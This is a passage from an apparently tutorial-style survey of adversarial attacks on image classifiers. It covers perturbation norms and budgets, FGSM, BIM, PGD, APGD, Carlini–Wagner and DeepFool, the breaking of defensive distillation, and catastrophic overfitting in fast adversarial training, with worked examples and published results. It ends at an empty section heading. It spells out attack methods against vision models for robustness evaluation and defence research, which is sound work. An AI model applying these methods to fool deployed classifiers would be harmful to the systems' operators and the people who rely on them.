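Testing a model in two norms doesn't establish its robustness in the third either. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model resisted every perturbation within the usual ℓ1 or ℓ∞ budget. An attacker could exceed both budgets by changing one coordinate by slightly more than 8/255 and spreading slightly more than the rest of the ℓ1 budget evenly over the others. That perturbation has an ℓ2 size of about 0.22, so the model could still fail well inside the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A linear classifier with the same ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness would resist every ℓ2 perturbation up to about 0.61, because a flat decision boundary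 that stays outside the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls must also stay outside their convex hull.

How much this matters in practice is clear from Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. They measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly after an attack, for a network trained on ℓ∞ adversarial examples. They then trained it briefly on a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ examples:

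| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ∞ examples | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% |
| After brief ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% |

Testing the first network with only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks would have missed its near-total failure under ℓ1. The second network also improved under ℓ2 without training on ℓ2 examples, which fits the argument for linear classifiers.

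Model rankings also depend on the norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models under four norms, using a range of budgets for each. The best model under ℓ∞ came 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2, while the best under ℓ1 came 16th under ℓ∞.

Budgets do not carry over between image sizes either. For ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues give the standard budgets as 40 in ℓ1, 3.0 in ℓ2 and 4/255 in ℓ∞. An Inception-v3 input has 268,203 coordinates, so changing each by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 8.1 and an ℓ1 norm of about 4,200, both above the budgets for those norms. The ℓ2 budget is six times the CIFAR-10 one, but spread evenly it allows a change of only 1.5/255 per coordinate, compared with 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10.

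Anyone comparing a model with published results should use the same norm, budget and pixel scale. For a specific application, it makes more sense to base them on what the attacker could change, physically or digitally. For example, an ℓ0 budget suits an attacker who controls a few pixels, and an ℓ∞ budget suits one who can alter the whole image slightly. These norms may not match what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which is best.

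### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD maximises the loss $J(x+\delta, y)$ while keeping $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$. A minimum-norm attack such as Carlini–Wagner instead tries to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x+\delta)\ne y,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

where $c$ is the class that the model predicts. (Carlini and Wagner pose it for a chosen target class $t$, so their constraint is $c(x+\delta)=t$.)

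The minimum-norm problem is harder because the predicted class changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. Attackers have to replace the constraint with something smoother, such as the margin loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) notes that fixed-budget attacks typically use all of ε to lower the model's confidence in the true class as far as possible. Minimum-norm attacks look for the nearest misclassified input, where the model may only barely favor the wrong class.

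A search over ε turns a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one. Let $m^*(\varepsilon)$ be the lowest margin loss that any perturbation within ε can reach. A larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does, so $m^*(\varepsilon)$ can never rise as ε grows. The smallest adversarial perturbation is therefore at the budget where $m^*(\varepsilon)$ crosses zero, and the attacker can close in on it from both sides. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, do this as follows:

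1. Run the attack at a starting budget: 100 in ℓ0, 10 in ℓ1, 1 in ℓ2 or 1/255 in ℓ∞.
2. Double the budget after a failure or halve it after a success, until one budget fails and another works.
3. Try the midpoint of the two and keep the half that still has a failure at one end and a success at the other. Repeat until ten runs are used up.

Suppose the attack needs an ℓ∞ budget of at least 5.3/255 to fool the model on some image. In units of 1/255, it fails at budgets of 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. The search then tries 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125, and returns 5.3125. Cinà and colleagues allowed 2,000 passes through the model per image, so each of the ten runs gets about 200.

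The search works well if the underlying attack is good. With this search, the fixed-budget attack APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, tied with DDN for first place among the ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. DDN was designed to find minimum-norm perturbations. If an attack sometimes fails at a budget where adversarial examples exist, the search returns a distance that is too large.

The dual norm gives a good first guess for ε. If the margin loss is $m$ and its gradient is $g$, a perturbation needs a budget of $m/\|g\|_q$ to reach the boundary under a linear model. With $m = 0.9$ and the gradient (3, −1, 0.5), the distance is 0.9/4.5 = 0.20 in ℓ∞, 0.28 in ℓ2 and 0.30 in ℓ1. Scionis and colleagues start from such an estimate in their minimum-norm version of APGD. The attack then shrinks the budget after a success and expands it after a failure, so a single run replaces repeated runs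 at different budgets.

Minimum-norm results also give the robust accuracy at any fixed budget ε, without another attack. Robust accuracy is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε, with a distance of 0 for images that the model already gets wrong. If five images have ℓ2 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.25 and 40% at ε = 0.5. Matyasko and Chau point out that PGD would need a separate run for each budget. The full curve of robust accuracy against ε is useful because the ranking of two models can change as ε grows. The curve is still an upper estimate, since an attack may miss smaller perturbations.

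### The norm belongs to the run

An attack's name is not enough to identify its norm. FGSM, BIM and PGD all have ℓ2 versions that follow the rescaled gradient, and researchers have also extended PGD to ℓ1 and ℓ0. AttackBench (Cinà et al.) lists BIM under a single norm in its overview of attacks but ranks it under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ in its results.

Sheatsley and colleagues treat the norm as one interchangeable part of an attack, alongside the loss, the optimiser and others. They recombined the parts of known attacks to produce 576 attacks, 568 of them new. Carlini–Wagner is harder to convert from one norm to another because its three versions are separate algorithms. The ℓ0 version repeatedly runs the ℓ2 version to find pixels it can leave unchanged.

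The label for a run should name the norm that the attack limits or minimises, not a norm used only to report sizes afterwards. An FGSM run with ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ is still an ℓ∞ attack if the ℓ2 size of its perturbations is also reported. A complete label for a PGD run would be "PGD, ℓ2, ε = 0.5, pixel values from 0 to 1". A minimum-norm attack has no ε, so the label gives the norm and the results give the distances.

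## One gradient step or many: FGSM, BIM and PGD

In their usual ℓ∞ form, FGSM, BIM and PGD all follow the sign of the gradient. They differ in how many steps they take and where they start.

### The three updates

FGSM takes a single step of size ε from the original image $x$:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

BIM takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. With $x^{(t)}$ for the image after $t$ steps and $x^{(0)} = x$, the update is:

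$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{(t)}, y))\big)$$

The projection Π moves a point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, Π clips each coordinate to the interval from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$ and to the range of valid pixel values. Under ℓ2, Π multiplies any perturbation $\delta$ longer than $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2$.

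PGD uses the same update but starts from a random point, $x^{(0)} = x + r$, with each $r_i$ drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The attacker can repeat the attack from other random points, in runs called restarts, and succeeds if any run fools the model. The method is called "descent" because it minimizes the negative of the loss, which is the same as maximizing the loss.

Papers use these names inconsistently. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack. It uses "PGD" for the multi-step update itself and adds the random start in its experiments. Some papers call BIM "I-FGSM", for iterative FGSM. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) sets the I-FGSM step to α = ε/T for T steps, so the perturbation cannot exceed ε and only PGD needs clipping.

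### The original experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. Softmax regression, a simple linear classifier, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A small maxout neural network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images with ε = 0.1. They had rescaled those images first, so this ε is not comparable with one on the 0–1 scale.

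Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with BIM on Inception-v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and perturbation budgets (ε) from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at ε = 2, but larger budgets reduced it little further until ε passed 32. At ε = 128 accuracy was close to zero, but people could not recognise the images either. BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM when ε was below 48.

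In a second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested an Inception-v3 network on 1,000 images with ε = 16. Its error rate was 65% under FGSM, which takes one step, and 78% under BIM with twenty steps. Aiming BIM at the class with the lowest predicted probability raised the error rate to 100%, a larger increase than the one from FGSM to BIM.

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train and test networks. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with ε = 8/255, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

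### An example where one step fails

Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by amounts $u$ and $v$, each between −1 and 1, and the margin loss is

$$m(u, v) = 0.5 - u - 0.2v + uv$$

The attack succeeds when the margin $m$ is negative. The gradient of $m$ is $(v - 1,\; u - 0.2)$, which equals (−1, −0.2) at the starting point (0, 0). Raising either pixel from there lowers the margin, so FGSM raises both by the full budget of 1. The margin at (1, 1) is 0.3, so the attack fails. A shorter step in the same direction also fails, because the margin along that diagonal never drops below 0.14.

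The cause is the term $uv$. Raising $v$ helps only while $u$ is below 0.2, and FGSM has no chance to notice that this has changed. BIM with α = 0.25 notices after its first step:

| Step | Position (u, v) | Margin | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.50 | raise u, raise v |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.26 | raise u, lower v |
| 2 | (0.50, 0) | 0 | raise u, lower v |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | −0.39 | raise u, lower v |
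| 4 | (1, −0.50) | −0.90 | lower v |

The attack succeeds at the third step. The lowest margin within the budget is −1.3, at (1, −1), and BIM needs six steps to reach it because $v$ first moved the wrong way. An attacker who sets α to ε/T has no extra steps to correct such a move. Kurakin and colleagues allowed extra steps, taking 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, with α = 1 on the 0–255 scale.

Iterative attacks can get stuck as well. From a random start at (−0.5, 0.75), one step leads to (−0.25, 1), where the margin is 0.3. The gradient for $u$ is zero there and $v$ is already at its limit, so more steps don't help. A restart from almost any point with $u$ above 0.2 succeeds, which is why attackers use several restarts.

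Real networks show similar non-linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined piecewise-linear networks and found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The linear approximation that FGSM relies on is therefore less reliable in that direction. It can still be good enough for small perturbation budgets, where Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM produces examples close to those from PGD.

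### What one step is good for

FGSM needs only one forward and one backward pass. This speed matters most in adversarial training, where the attack has to run on every batch of images. Adversarial training takes one backward pass per attack step and another to update the weights, so each batch needs eight backward passes with seven-step PGD and two with FGSM. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports timings consistent with these counts. An epoch (one run through the CIFAR-10 training images) took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM.

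One-step examples also survive printing and photographing better than multi-step ones. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images made with ε = 16, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. They chose images that had fooled the network with high confidence before printing. Once photographed, 5.1% of the FGSM examples, 60.0% of the BIM examples and 87.5% of those aimed at the least likely class no longer fooled the network.

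The size of FGSM's advantage in transfer, already seen with the ResNet-50 surrogate, depends on which images are counted. In the second paper by Kurakin and colleagues, examples that had fooled one Inception network also fooled another 54% of the time on average for FGSM and 39% for BIM. This comparison leaves out the fact that BIM fools the first network more often and so has more examples to transfer. When every image the attacker tried is counted, the second network's average error rate was 51% under FGSM and 46% under BIM.

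### Label leaking

Goodfellow and colleagues were the first to train a network on FGSM examples, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, a low error rate on one-step examples proved to be weak evidence of robustness, for two reasons.

Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking when they trained Inception-v3 on FGSM examples. The network correctly classified 88.7% of FGSM images with ε = 8, compared with 76.6% of unaltered images. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and the resulting perturbation is simple enough for the network to learn to read the label from it.

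They recommended giving the attack the model's predicted label instead of the true one. This changes the attack only on images the model already gets wrong, and only those images can raise accuracy above its normal level. Alternatively, the attack can target a random or least likely class. A network trained and tested on least-likely-class steps scored 77.3% on unaltered images and 73.4% on altered ones with ε = 8. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable.

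The attack's use of true labels may not fully explain label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) observed label leaking even when the attack never used them. The paper suggests that one-step training makes the loss surface curve near each image, so that a small step along the gradient can lower the loss.

Preventing label leaking does not make a network robust to iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on least-likely-class steps, which do not leak, and attacked it with ε = 16:

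| Attack | Normal training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| BIM towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The figures are the shares of images still classified correctly. The training more than doubled accuracy against the one-step attack and made almost no difference against the iterative ones.

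### Catastrophic overfitting

The second problem is more sudden. During one-step adversarial training, a network's accuracy under PGD can fall to zero within a few epochs while its accuracy under FGSM rises. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. They also found that a random start could prevent it, at least in short training runs. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts:

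| Training attack | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The two collapsed networks have the highest or nearly the highest accuracy on unaltered images, so ordinary accuracy gives no warning.

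Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM with a random start was as effective for training as PGD, although PGD still led by more than four points in this comparison. They also confirmed the robustness of small MNIST networks without relying on an attack, by computing exactly which images had any adversarial example within ε = 0.1. They found that 96.8% of images had none after FGSM training, and 96.7% had none after PGD training.

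Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it shows the network more varied perturbations, since plain FGSM moves almost every pixel by exactly ε. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that it helps by making perturbations shorter on average, because the linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. With α = ε, a random start cuts the average squared length to about two-thirds of FGSM's. The collapse at α = 16/255 fits both explanations. A step of 2ε moves every pixel to the edge of the budget wherever it started, so the perturbations are neither varied nor short.

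*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network began to collapse. The network recovered each time and ended up robust, while training with a random start alone overfitted after about 15,000 batches. This suggests that the random start is not the only way to recover from a collapse.

*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 a random start only delayed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. A random start also works less well at larger perturbation budgets. With ε = 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.2% accuracy under PGD after one-step training with a random start, compared with 30.7% after ten-step PGD training.

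*SORA* (2026) reviews later remedies, including larger random starts, penalties on abnormal adversarial examples, step sizes chosen for each image, and starting from perturbations saved earlier in training. The cause of the collapse is still under study. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsing network loses nearly all the features shared by several classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a planted trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) describes the collapse as weight drift.

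Anyone who trains on one-step examples should run a short PGD test on a small batch throughout training and keep the weights from before any collapse in PGD accuracy. FGSM can't replace PGD in this test, because accuracy under FGSM rises when the collapse happens.

### Momentum and adaptive step sizes

BIM uses only the current gradient, so its direction can swing from step to step. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced MI-FGSM, which keeps a running sum of gradients and follows its sign:

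$$g^{(t+1)} = \mu\, g^{(t)} + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{(t)}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^{(t)}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{(t+1)} = x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{(t+1)})$$

The accumulated gradient starts at zero, and dividing each new gradient by its ℓ1 norm stops a single large one from dominating. When the decay factor μ is 0, the attack is ordinary BIM. Momentum is meant to steady the direction and carry the attack past poor local maxima, and it helps adversarial examples keep transferring to other models as the number of steps grows.

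Momentum can also slow the attack down. In the two-pixel example with μ = 1, the first gradient keeps $v$ rising for one step too long. The attack still succeeds at the third step, but its margin after four steps is −0.5, compared with −0.9 for BIM.

The step size matters as well. Small steps may not get far enough, and large ones can keep jumping over the best point. APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), begins with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls:

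1. Start with a step size of 2ε and add some momentum to each update.
2. Check progress at set points, which come closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, the first three are at steps 22, 41 and 57.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Halve it also if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then.
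4. After halving, return to the best point so far and continue from there.

With APGD, the user chooses only the number of steps. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD with a fixed step size soon stopped improving, while APGD kept finding higher losses and generally left the models with lower accuracy.

### Two studies from 2026

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the path of a PGD attack reveals how robust a model is. He trained three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD and three restarts:

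| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then recorded single runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. Most images fooled the normally trained network after the first step, so extra steps matter mainly against models with some robustness. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracy at ε = 0.2 differed by 60 points. Durgule therefore concluded that loss curves are a poor measure of robustness.

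That conclusion does not follow from this comparison. The loss curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1, where the two networks are almost equally accurate, so their curves should be similar. Durgule found that the step at which an attack first succeeds separates the networks more clearly. But at ε = 0.1, the two networks still classified correctly about 85% and 89% of the images they had classified correctly before the full attack, so they could not differ much on this measure. His result on gradient direction is more informative. The cosine between successive gradients at the start of the attack averaged 0.76 for the network trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the other, so a steadier gradient does not indicate greater robustness. All of these results come from one small architecture and one dataset.

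The other study, *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), proposes a new attack called sequential difference maximization. It starts from the fact that a higher cross-entropy does not always mean an error. In one of its examples, PGD lowered the true class's probability to 30%, but no other class had a higher probability, so the classification was still correct. Another attack left the true class at 35%, which gave a lower loss, but succeeded because it raised a wrong class to 57%.

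SDM divides its steps into stages. The first stage lowers the true class's probability. Each later stage lowers the probability of one other class, first the second-highest, then the third, and so on, so that the leading wrong class gains. A full set of stages is a cycle, and a run of 100 steps has two cycles of five stages, with ten steps per stage.

Liu and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained versions of the network ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and 500 steps in total per attack. These are the average success rates:

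| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PGD | 49.3% |
| APGD | 50.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, adapted to a fixed budget | 52.5% |
| SDM | 54.3% |

SDM was the strongest attack, but it beat the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack by less than two points. Like SDM, that attack compares the true class with other classes, so much of SDM's gain over PGD may come from a better loss, and less of it from the stages.

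The results also qualify an earlier argument for PGD. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would reach a much higher loss. That may be true, but an attacker's goal is to make the network misclassify images, not to maximize the loss. On another CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues found 190 images where Carlini–Wagner succeeded and PGD failed, and SDM failed on only 20 of these.

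Two of their other claims are weaker. They report that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget, but in their own CIFAR-10 results APGD was stronger at 16/255 and above. They also found APGD weak in very short runs, but they had divided each run's steps among five restarts. In a ten-step run, APGD therefore had two steps per start and never reached its first useful check. They acknowledge that they chose SDM's numbers of cycles, stages and steps by trial and error, and that these may need retuning for a new model.

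### What "iterative" leaves open

An attack with two steps and an attack with two thousand are both iterative. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained MNIST network, with ε = 0.3, in several ways. The passes in this table count one forward and one backward pass per step:

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Passes per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 80 | 93.2% |
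| PGD | 100 | 1 | 200 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 1,600 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 89.3% |

The weakest and strongest PGD runs differ by about four points in accuracy and a factor of fifty in computation. They differ more from each other than the weakest PGD run does from FGSM, even though FGSM is a one-step attack and both PGD runs are iterative.

How far an attack can move a pixel depends on both the number of steps and the step size α. After a random start, a pixel may have to cross the whole interval from −ε to ε, so α times the number of steps should be at least 2ε. Two attacks used by Mądry and colleagues fall short of this. Their 40-step attack used steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.4 in an interval 0.6 wide. Their seven-step attack on CIFAR-10 could move a pixel by at most 14 on the 0–255 scale, in an interval 16 wide.

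Attacks with the same number of steps can also require very different amounts of computation. PGD needs one forward and one backward pass per step, but SPSA estimates each gradient from many forward passes. A useful description of a run gives the loss, norm, budget, step size, number of steps and number of restarts, for example "PGD on cross-entropy, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, α = 2/255, 50 steps, 10 restarts". It should also give the number of passes for attacks that use more than one forward and one backward pass per step.

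## Finding the smallest perturbation: the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and later methods

The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack is a minimum-norm attack and, unlike BIM and PGD, needs no perturbation budget. The earlier L-BFGS attack by Szegedy and colleagues searched for small perturbations by minimising the distance from the original input plus a penalty that falls as the model nears an error. Carlini and Wagner kept this approach and tested which penalty, optimiser and method of keeping pixel values valid worked best.

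### The objective

The attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(m(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin loss, the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. The first term pulls the image back towards the original, the second pushes it towards an error, and the constant $c$ sets the balance. This is the untargeted form. Carlini and Wagner aimed for a chosen class $t$, so their $m$ is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of $t$.

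The confidence setting κ sets how far past the boundary the attack goes. Once the margin reaches −κ, the second term stops falling, and only reducing the distance can lower the loss further. With κ = 0 the result is barely misclassified, as a search for the smallest perturbation requires. With κ = 40 the wrong class's logit has to lead by 40, which takes a larger perturbation.

The margin loss uses logits because probabilities make $c$ almost impossible to set. Suppose the true class leads one other class by 10 logits. Cutting the lead to 9 raises the wrong class's probability from 0.00005 to 0.00012. Near the boundary, going from a lead of 0.5 to a deficit of 0.5 raises it from 0.38 to 0.62. Both changes reduce the margin loss by 1, but the second raises the probability about 3,000 times as much. With a probability-based loss, a $c$ large enough for the attack to make progress at the start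 is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the loss outweighs the distance term.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST. Two of them differed only in whether they subtracted logits or probabilities. With random target classes, the logit version always succeeded, while the probability version succeeded 44% of the time. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations had a larger average ℓ2 size, 4.35 compared with 3.47 for the logit version.

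### Valid pixels and the optimiser

The attack keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 by optimising a new variable $w$ in place of the pixels:

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so every $w$ gives a valid image. Clipping after each step can disturb optimisers that use momentum. Clipping inside the objective creates regions where the gradient is zero and a pixel can get stuck. In the MNIST tests, tanh (3.47) did about as well as clipping after each step (3.41), while clipping inside the objective did worse (4.11).

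The optimiser is Adam, which sets a separate step size for each coordinate from running averages of past gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good examples but took longer.

Stored images use whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, and the perturbations are often so small that rounding can undo them. Carlini and Wagner rounded their results and, when this broke an attack, repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time.

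### The search over c

No single $c$ suits every image, so the attack runs the whole optimisation for several values. The linear example used earlier for budgets shows how one round works. The margin is 0.9 and its gradient is (3, −1, 0.5), with length 3.20, so the nearest error is at distance 0.9/3.20 = 0.28. With $c$ = 0.1, the round goes as follows:

1. Adam starts near the original image and moves against the gradient. The margin term pushes outwards with a constant strength of 0.1 × 3.20 = 0.32.
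2. The distance term pulls back with strength $2d$ at distance $d$. The two balance at $d$ = 0.16.
3. The margin there is 0.9 − 3.20 × 0.16 = 0.39. It is still positive, so the model is still right and the round has failed.
4. The search records 0.1 as too small and tries a larger $c$.

Common implementations multiply $c$ by ten until a round succeeds. Here $c$ = 1 takes the image to the boundary, at distance 0.28. The search then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest $c$ that failed and the smallest that succeeded. It tries 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, which succeed, and then 0.156, which fails. The smallest $c$ that works is about 0.176. The attack returns the shortest successful perturbation from all the rounds.

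In a linear model, every successful $c$ leads to the same distance. In a real network, a large $c$ makes the first steps go in whichever direction reduces the margin fastest, which may lead to a misclassified point farther from the original image. On MNIST, values of $c$ below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always did but gave larger perturbations. The smallest successful $c$ gave a distance within 5% of the best for 70% of images.

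### The original results and defensive distillation

On ImageNet, the attack made Inception-v3 assign a randomly chosen wrong class to each of the 1,000 test images, using perturbations with an average ℓ2 norm of 0.96. FGSM, which Carlini and Wagner ran with a search for the smallest ε that worked, produced the chosen class 2% of the time.

The result that made the attack famous was its success against defensive distillation, then a leading defence. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the following procedure:

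1. Train a network whose logits are divided by a temperature $T$ before the softmax.
2. Record its probabilities on the training images as "soft labels". A handwritten 7 might get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the soft labels, with the same $T$.
4. Use the second network with $T$ = 1.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an ℓ0 attack that changes pixels in pairs. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They also found that distillation could shrink gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, which they took as a sign of a smoother, more robust model.

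The tiny gradients had a simpler cause. A network trained with $T$ = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger to offset the softmax's division by $T$. At $T$ = 1, a lead of 5 logits becomes a lead of 500, and the wrong class's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. That rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient of the cross-entropy also vanishes, an effect called gradient masking.

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient, and made two smaller changes to the ℓ0 attack. It now succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. Their L2 attack, published a month later, did not need this repair because the margin loss bypasses the softmax. It succeeded every time, with these average ℓ2 sizes:

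| Target class | Ordinary network | Distilled network, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, random | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That understates the change on CIFAR-10, where the distances roughly doubled, but 0.36 is still within the usual budget of 0.5. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and distance. The earlier attack's low success rates were due to a weakness in the attack itself.

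Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation by raising the confidence parameter κ. Examples built on an ordinary MNIST network with κ = 40 fooled the distilled network almost every time, so the attack did not need the distilled network's gradients. A κ of 20 was enough for examples to transfer between two ordinary networks.

### What the search costs

A common setting is nine values of $c$ with up to 10,000 steps each, for a total of up to 90,000 steps per image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that, even with early stopping, this setting needed about 54,000 gradient computations on MNIST and took more than 35 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images on one graphics card.

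Fixing $c$ in advance to save time is hard because the best value varies widely between images. Rony and colleagues found that it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST, and that adversarially trained networks often needed larger values. When they allowed only 100 steps and one $c$, even when tuned for the dataset, success at the hardest target class on MNIST fell from 100% to 31.7%.

### Jumping to a linearised boundary

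DeepFool is older than the Carlini–Wagner attack and has no $c$. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as linear near the current image and jump straight to the nearest boundary:

$$\delta = -\frac{m}{\|g\|_2^2}\,g$$

With the margin and gradient from the example, this gives (−0.26, 0.09, −0.04), whose length is 0.28. Because the example is linear, one step replaces the search over $c$. On a real network, DeepFool recomputes the gradient and takes another step, repeating until the prediction changes. It then lengthens the perturbation by 2% to make sure the image is past the boundary.

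With several classes, the nearest boundary may not be the runner-up's. Suppose the runner-up's logit is 0.6 below the top logit and the gradient of that gap has length 2, so its boundary is 0.3 away. Another class's logit may be 1 below the top, but if the gradient of its gap has length 5, its boundary is only 0.2 away. DeepFool therefore computes a gradient for each class and compares the distances.

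DeepFool stops at the first error and does not look for a closer one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. On robust models, its perturbations can be much larger than necessary. Rony and colleagues measured an average distance of 4.96 for DeepFool and 2.08 for Carlini–Wagner on an adversarially trained MNIST network.

Published comparisons of the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool conflict. On Inception-v3, Carlini and Wagner reported average untargeted distances of 0.32 for their attack and 0.91 for DeepFool, whereas Rony and colleagues reported 0.47 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.38 for DeepFool. The test images differed, and Carlini and Wagner approximated the untargeted case by trying 100 target classes per image. The code may also matter, since Cinà and colleagues tested more than 100 attack implementations for AttackBench and found faults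 that kept many of them from finding better solutions.

### Adjusting the radius during the run

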